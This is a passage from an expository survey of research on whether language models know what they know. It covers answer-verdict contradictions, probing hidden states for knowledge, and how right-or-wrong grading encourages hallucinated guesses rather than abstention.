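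### Contradictions and misjudged work

A model can also reject an answer it has just given. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues report in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) that ChatGPT correctly gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

In one test, researchers asked models for one right answer and one wrong answer to the same question, then checked in a separate prompt whether the model's judgment matched its own labels. Guessing would give 50% agreement. GPT-4's judgments matched its labels on 95% of trivia questions, 76% of sums and 62% of a harder kind of puzzle. One such puzzle was to change a single number in 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the total becomes 52. Replacing the 4 with a 1 works, and checking it takes only two multiplications and an addition. GPT-4 scored low on these puzzles even though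 their answers should be easy to check, but the prompt asked for an immediate True or False, which left the model little chance to do the sum.

When a model's answer and its verdict on that answer contradict each other, either one may be wrong. The model may have given a wrong answer and then correctly rejected it. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca, a 30-billion-parameter model, on only its own answers and verdicts that agreed. This raised its consistency from 60% to 93% and made both its answers and its verdicts more accurate, although nobody had marked any of them right or wrong. Some of the original contradictions must therefore have come from how the model responded to the two prompts, not from missing knowledge.

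*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common sense. On ten of them, at least one model was better than people at writing an acceptable response but worse at picking the right response from a list. GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. GPT-4 also wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, but when asked about the story, it answered that they had sketched only one design.

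Choosing is a stricter test than writing, because only one option on a list counts as right, while many summaries are acceptable. This difference alone cannot explain the result, because people took the same tests and did better at choosing. But it does mean that subtracting one score from the other doesn't measure how much a model understands.

Models can also overrate their own work. When Song and colleagues had Qwen models score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10. A model that generally overrates its answers can still rank them correctly, but it is a poor judge of whether to hand a task to a person.

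### Facts that models recognize before they can recall

Davidson and colleagues found a wider gap for facts than Song and colleagues did. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight models on sentences stating them. After each training pass, they asked every model to produce the facts, confirm true versions and reject false ones.

The models learned to judge the invented facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could tell true from false at well above chance while almost never giving the answer itself. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to judge them faded more slowly and levelled off at a higher point. More exposure to a fact usually closed the gap between judging it and producing it.

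The two studies may disagree because their methods differed. Song and colleagues asked whether a model could sort its own right answers from its own wrong ones, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the false versions and followed facts while the models were still learning them. Such half-learned facts may be only a small share of the questions on an ordinary test.

Some facts do seem to be in that state in large commercial models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones, an average of 84%. Comparing 84% with 50% exaggerates the gap, because guessing gets half of the verdicts right but almost never produces a correct score. If the model had recognized only the half of the scores it could produce and guessed on the rest, it would have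 averaged 75%. It would average 84% if it recognized 68% of the scores and guessed on the others. So it recognized some scores that it could not produce, but the gap between recognizing and producing is closer to 18 percentage points than 34.

This kind of recognition can be imprecise. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and trained the models again, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 made a similar mistake about the American music charts. When asked whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week, they were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that position a week earlier or later. Their judgments seem to depend partly on whether the song is associated with the position in any week, much as familiarity with a name can be mistaken for knowledge of a fact.

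### Hidden knowledge

A model's hidden states may distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its stated verdicts do. Orgad, Toker and colleagues found signs of this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). They used probes to read the hidden states at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Paris" in a longer sentence, and to choose among 30 sampled answers. They reported that a model sometimes encodes the right answer while producing a wrong one.

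Success at marking single answers is weak evidence of knowledge, however, because a model can register that it is unsure of an answer without having any idea what the right one is. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge by comparing answers to the same question. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and let S be any method of scoring an answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to S, is

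K = (pairs in which S scores the right answer higher) / (all pairs)

K works like an AUROC for a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure. If a score taken from the model's hidden states gives a higher K than every score taken from its output probabilities, the researchers say the model has hidden knowledge.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The correct answer is Volvo Buses, which made the B58 as a bus, and "Volvo" also counts as right. However, B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers.

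| Answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The probability of producing an answer ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" last, so K is 3/8. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and level with "BMW Group", and it ranks "Volvo" above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 8/8.

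Like Forecaster B, the probe ranks well even though its numbers are off, since even the right answers score below 0.5.

The full study tested three models, each with about 8 or 9 billion parameters, on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers, which another language model graded. The researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions.

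The probe gave a higher K than any output score for every combination of model and question type. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of P(True), the best output score. This is a relative difference, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%. The advantage ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

For 56% of the questions, none of the sampled answers was right. The researchers then added the right answer to the list. For 9% of all questions, the probe scored the added answer above every wrong one, though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%.

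The probe may have learned to favour cleanly worded answers, which could explain part of that result. It was trained on pairs in which the right answer was the model's greedy answer and the wrong one was sampled at a high temperature. The added answers came from a database, while the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 1, which produces some oddly worded text. All the questions ask for names, which leaves less room for such differences, but a control with clean wrong names from the same database would show whether wording affected the result.

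The practical gain was also modest. Greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3%. If the samples had always included the right answer, the probe would have reached 32.0%. A method that can choose only from answers the model writes therefore could not use most of the hidden knowledge.

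Similarly, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained a linear model on language models' hidden states to estimate economic statistics, using a few dozen labelled examples. The estimates were often more accurate than the numbers the language models wrote, especially for less common statistics. The language models need not have stored the statistics for this to work. If the hidden states represent how rich or urban a region is, a linear model can use that to estimate the region's unemployment rate well.

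### How much of the knowledge is really hidden

Probe results depend heavily on which false statements the test uses. An influential 2023 study by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34" and "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the study and got almost the same results, with an average accuracy of up to 83% for Llama 2 7B, though a language model would hardly ever write that a zebra flies.

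They then had Llama 2 7B and another open model, OPT 6.7B, answer each trivia question ten times, and kept only the questions that a model got right about half the time. This gave roughly equal numbers of true and false statements, all in the model's own words. New probes trained on such statements were right only 56–59% of the time on average, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Keeping only half-right questions prevents a probe from doing well just by recognizing hard questions, but it also selects the facts the model is least certain of. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probes mostly on facts the model probably knew, and tested them on the same four types of question. The low scores that Servedio and colleagues report therefore do not disprove hidden knowledge, but they show that a probe's success on artificial falsehoods is weak evidence that it can detect a model's own mistakes.

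Comparing answers to the same question can also reveal information that comparing across questions misses. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies a type of model that passes text through the same layers repeatedly. Hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to a predictor that already accounted for how hard each question was. But they could be used to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which no measure of the question's difficulty can do.

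In other cases, an error is easy to see in the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tested this on logical conclusions written by models, comparing probes with ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. When the answers were marked by simple keyword matching, the visible features predicted correctness about as well as the probes did (AUROC 0.870 against 0.856). When two other language models marked them more carefully, the visible features were clearly better for a 4-billion-parameter model (0.947 against 0.818), because the models often failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions. A wrong name in reply to a trivia question looks just like a right one, so this objection has less force for recall.

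The same researchers then removed the visible clues by having models answer only YES or NO when asked whether a conclusion followed. Qwen3 0.6B answered YES for all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

Most of this apparently hidden knowledge had reached the output. The difference between the model's raw scores for YES and NO separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The score for YES was always higher, but by a smaller margin for invalid conclusions. Moving only the cut-off between YES and NO raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, just as examples had mainly improved the calibration of P(True) in 2022. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the raw scores was only 0.008.

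A badly placed cut-off cannot explain the 40% advantage in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on how a method ranks the answers. But the probe in that comparison was trained on thousands of marked answers, while P(True) was not. A fairer comparison would train a predictor on everything in the output, then test whether adding the hidden states improves it.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did something similar with a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states to an output-based predictor raised its AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, because the output-based predictor was already close to perfect. All four gains were statistically significant. However, the study tested single answers rather than rankings of several answers to the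 same question, where the evidence for hidden knowledge is strongest.

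## Whether hallucination comes from missing self-knowledge or from rewarded guessing

When a model gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it doesn't know, it may have had no sign that the answer was doubtful. The remedy is then more knowledge or better detection of errors. The model may instead have had such a sign and answered anyway because its training rewarded guessing, in which case the remedy is to change how developers score models.

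The two explanations predict different results when the rewards change. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. A new test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer, so answering everything scores 60 − 3 × 40 = −60. If the model cannot separate its doubtful answers from its reliable ones, its best option is to decline every question and score 0. If it can separate 50 questions that it gets right 90% of the time from 50 that it gets right 30% of the time, it can answer only the first 50, getting 45 right and 5 wrong, and score 30.

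As with the hallucination rate, a drop in wrong answers is weak evidence that a model has a usable signal of whether it knows the answer, unless it also still gives most of its right answers.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known version of the reward explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining leads to errors even if every statement in the training text is true, and that post-training fails to remove them because most tests count "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

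Their first step links writing to judging. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a judge in this test. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The model's error rate when it writes then satisfies

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

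Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's own output above it.

Suppose the judge wrongly rejects valid statements that make up 20% of the training text. Half of the test consists of errors, so the judge is wrong on at least 10% of the test. The model gives each rejected statement a low probability. If δ is zero, low-probability statements also make up 20% of the model's own output. Nearly all of that 20% must be errors, because there are far more plausible errors than valid statements. For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know"), so the ratio of valid statements to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.005.

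Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model whose δ is far from zero could reduce its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues make a similar argument.

The second step concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If many of the birthdays in a training text appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Alan Turing used this idea to estimate the chance that the next item in a sample will be new. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr, as the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

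error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For a billion training examples about birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms add up to about 0.01, so a calibrated base model would give wrong birthdays at least 19% of the time. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

The floor applies only to calibrated base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

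The floor also doesn't imply that self-knowledge is missing. A model that cannot pick the right date out of 365 may still have clear signs that it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Software could have detected the disagreement and withheld the answer.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

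Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right, whether or not its confidence is accurate.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target, t, in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for an error. For a model with a probability p of being right, the average score for answering is

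p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Answering at 60% confidence then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, while abstaining earns 0.

To find out how common right-or-wrong grading is, they examined ten tests from prominent leaderboards, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA (science questions) and SWE-bench (programming tasks). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Admitting ignorance might get 3 or 4 points, less than a fair reply with factual errors, which might get 5 or 6.

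The survey shows that the incentive existed in 2025, but it does not show how many hallucinations the incentive caused. The scores can matter even if developers do not train on these tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores also influence which data, designs and models developers choose.

The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The last row of the comparison shows GPT-5-mini under instructions never to abstain.

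| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A leaderboard that counted only right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. The table is also good evidence that GPT-5-mini had a usable signal of whether it knew an answer, because it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When it had to guess, it attempted a further 61.7% of the questions and got about 9% of those right, which raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points.

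Kalai and colleagues (2025) name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes of hallucination, but they do not separate the two empirically. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out this gap and complements their theory with an experiment that compares questions about obscure but real subjects with unanswerable questions. A model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest reply differs.

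The *Nature* version adds an experiment. It also concedes that ordinary tests are closer to normal use, because they don't specify how confident a model should be before it answers, and real users rarely do either.

### Errors with no warning sign

A high-certainty hallucination is a wrong answer that the model gives with as much confidence as its right ones. Changing the penalty for wrong answers does little to prevent such errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining scores 0, a model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points for giving it. The penalty would have to exceed 19 points for abstaining to have the higher expected score, and the model would then also withhold every right answer in which it was 95% confident.

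The associated errors described earlier, such as giving Obama's birthplace as Chicago, come close to this case, because the usual signals distinguish them from correct answers only weakly or not at all. Cheang and colleagues also found that the overall size of Llama 3 8B's hidden states at the subject's name was about the same for associated errors as for correct answers, but up to about 5% smaller for unassociated errors.

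Agreement across samples cannot detect self-consistent errors either, though a different signal might still catch some of them. The evidence that the usual signals miss these errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model contains no sign of them.

### Ignorance that a model could act on

For obscure facts, the evidence suggests the opposite. Aijaz and colleagues simulated a system that decides whether to answer each question about Arab culture. With Gemma 4 12B in Arabic, the system cut hallucinations from 90.3% of questions to 1.6%, while accuracy fell only from 8.5% to 6.9%.

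However, the system used the answer key instead of the model's self-assessment. It drew one answer and let the model answer again only if that answer matched the key. If six of a model's eight sampled answers to a question were right, the model would get to answer again with a probability of 6/8. Its second answer, drawn from the remaining seven, would then be right with a probability of 5/7. If none of the eight were right, the model would never get to answer again.

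A real system has no answer key. If it had one, it could show the user the first answer only when it was right, and would never hallucinate. The 56-fold reduction mostly shows that a model that gets an obscure fact right once will usually get it right again. The loss of 1.6 points is almost a fifth of the model's right answers.

The probe described earlier, which had an AUROC of 0.923 for Gemma 4 12B, is better evidence of a signal inside the model. As a rough estimate, if the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, a cut-off that kept 81% of the right answers, as in the simulation, would let through about 13% of the wrong ones. Hallucinations would fall from 90% to about 12% of questions, an eightfold reduction. The real rate would probably be higher, because the probe's test left out facts that the model sometimes got right.

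Even so, the model barely used this information, abstaining on about 1% of the questions. This may be partly because the prompt asked for a concise answer and did not mention abstaining.

Gemma did reason at greater length when it lacked a fact. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, it averaged 1,062 tokens of reasoning about unknown facts in Arabic and 561 about known ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B also wrote about twice as much for unknown facts, while Qwen3.6 35B wrote about the same amount for both. Yet nearly all of the reasoning about unknown facts led to a wrong answer.

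### Stating the penalty to a finished model

Several experiments from 2026 change only the scoring information in the prompt. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models of the time the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a stated scoring rule. They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed and abstained if they did not. The table gives the average score per question when 1 point is deducted for each error.

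| Model | No rule stated | Rule stated | Consistency check, no rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule raised every model's score. Abstaining at random would have moved these positive scores closer to zero, so the models must have had some sense of which answers to withhold, unless the rule also led them to better answers.

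However, the models did not use all the information they had. Even without a stated rule, the consistency check, which relied only on the models' own answers and judgements, did better than the rule for Gemini and GPT-5 and about as well for the other two. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

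Small open models respond even less. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and some larger models, on trivia and PopQA questions. The prompts stated how confident a model needed to be before it should answer. Some also limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often models abstained.

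| Model | Rule only, 50% threshold | Rule only, 90% | With "I abstain" line, 50% | With line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

A higher threshold should make a model abstain more, but with the rule alone, the 12 versions abstained slightly less as the threshold rose. Adding the extra line made them abstain much more often, but the threshold still made almost no difference. The 12 versions were already abstaining 93% of the time, so they had little room to increase. Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 had plenty of room, and their abstention rates also barely changed.

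The rule may fail because a model has no good estimate of its chance of being right, or because it doesn't apply the rule to that estimate. To separate these possibilities, Moon showed the 12 versions one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. Even then they hardly applied the rule, averaging 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some of the models also gave weight to their own judgement of the answer, so the test does not completely isolate the failure to apply the rule.

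Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 did better on this test, with 0.46 and 0.31, but that ability did not carry over to decisions about their own answers. A model can therefore have a useful signal and a stated reason to use it, and still fail to use it in those decisions.

Moon's review of other experiments describes a similar pattern. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models abstained at nearly the same rate when the stated penalty changed, but applying a cut-off to their stated confidence afterwards improved their results. The models in *I-CALM* (2026) responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to the size of the penalty for errors. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, large models abstained more as the confidence required to answer rose, but GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions when the requirement was only 10%.

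### Changing the rewards during training

These experiments test whether a trained model follows a new rule. They don't directly test Kalai and colleagues' claim about why models guess, because a model that learned to guess under one scoring system may keep guessing under another. Experiments that change the rewards during training test the claim more directly. Damani and colleagues' reward for accurate confidence, described earlier, made a model's stated confidence more informative.

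*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applied fixed penalties for errors while training models on logic puzzles. The models' patterns of abstention varied with the penalty. Early in training, they abstained too often, and abstention on easy puzzles briefly reached 97% before settling at a lower level. According to Moon, models each trained with a single high penalty did better than an external cut-off, while a single model given the penalty in its prompt responded weakly to it.

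Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold, using example decisions at 50% and 90%. At 50%, the trained model answered 31% of the questions. At 30%, which was not used in training, it should have answered more but answered only 17%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds. It answered 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, which was not one of the four.

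Both versions had learned fragile behavior. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question made both answer about 93% of the questions at the 75% threshold. The first version also chose which questions to answer no better than a control trained on another model's pattern of knowledge, so Moon concludes that it had learned which questions are generally hard. In a single run with Qwen2.5 7B, however, training on the model's own pattern gave a small advantage.

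### Which errors each explanation covers

Moon's results let us roughly estimate how much of the hallucination in the 12 small models each explanation accounts for. In one test, software gave a model's answer only if the answer's recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold. The table compares this method with the models' own decisions under the prompt with the "I abstain" line, and with a perfect judge that withholds every wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns points equal to the threshold (0.5 at 50%). Each figure is the average gain per question over always abstaining.

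| Threshold | Models' own decisions | Cut-off on P(True) | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 75% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 90% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

At the 50% threshold, the P(True) cut-off achieved 39% of the possible gain, while the models' own decisions achieved 11%. The difference is the value of a signal that the models had but did not use. The cut-off achieved only 10% of the possible gain at the 75% threshold and about 2% at 90%. P(True) was good enough to remove many poor guesses, but not to identify answers that were almost certainly right. A probe or a stronger model might do better. The cut-off also relied on marked answers to questions from the same datasets. When Moon recalibrated P(True) on trivia and applied it to PopQA, the result at 75% was worse than always abstaining.

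Rewarded guessing best explains wrong answers about obscure people, dates and places. Models' answers to these questions often vary, and their hidden states differ from those for known facts. Better scoring should reduce these errors if developers use it in training, and software can already catch many of them. Missing self-knowledge best explains confident errors that a model repeats or bases on a strong but misleading association.

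Other errors come from a poor method. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while a related model spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute such mistakes to models processing text as tokens instead of letters.

In Cheang and colleagues' dataset, associated errors made up 16% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers overall but 29% of those about the most popular subjects. People probably ask about popular subjects more often, so these errors may be more common in everyday use than in tests full of obscure facts. Self-consistent errors do not become rarer as models get larger, while other errors do, so confident errors may also make up a larger share of errors as models improve.
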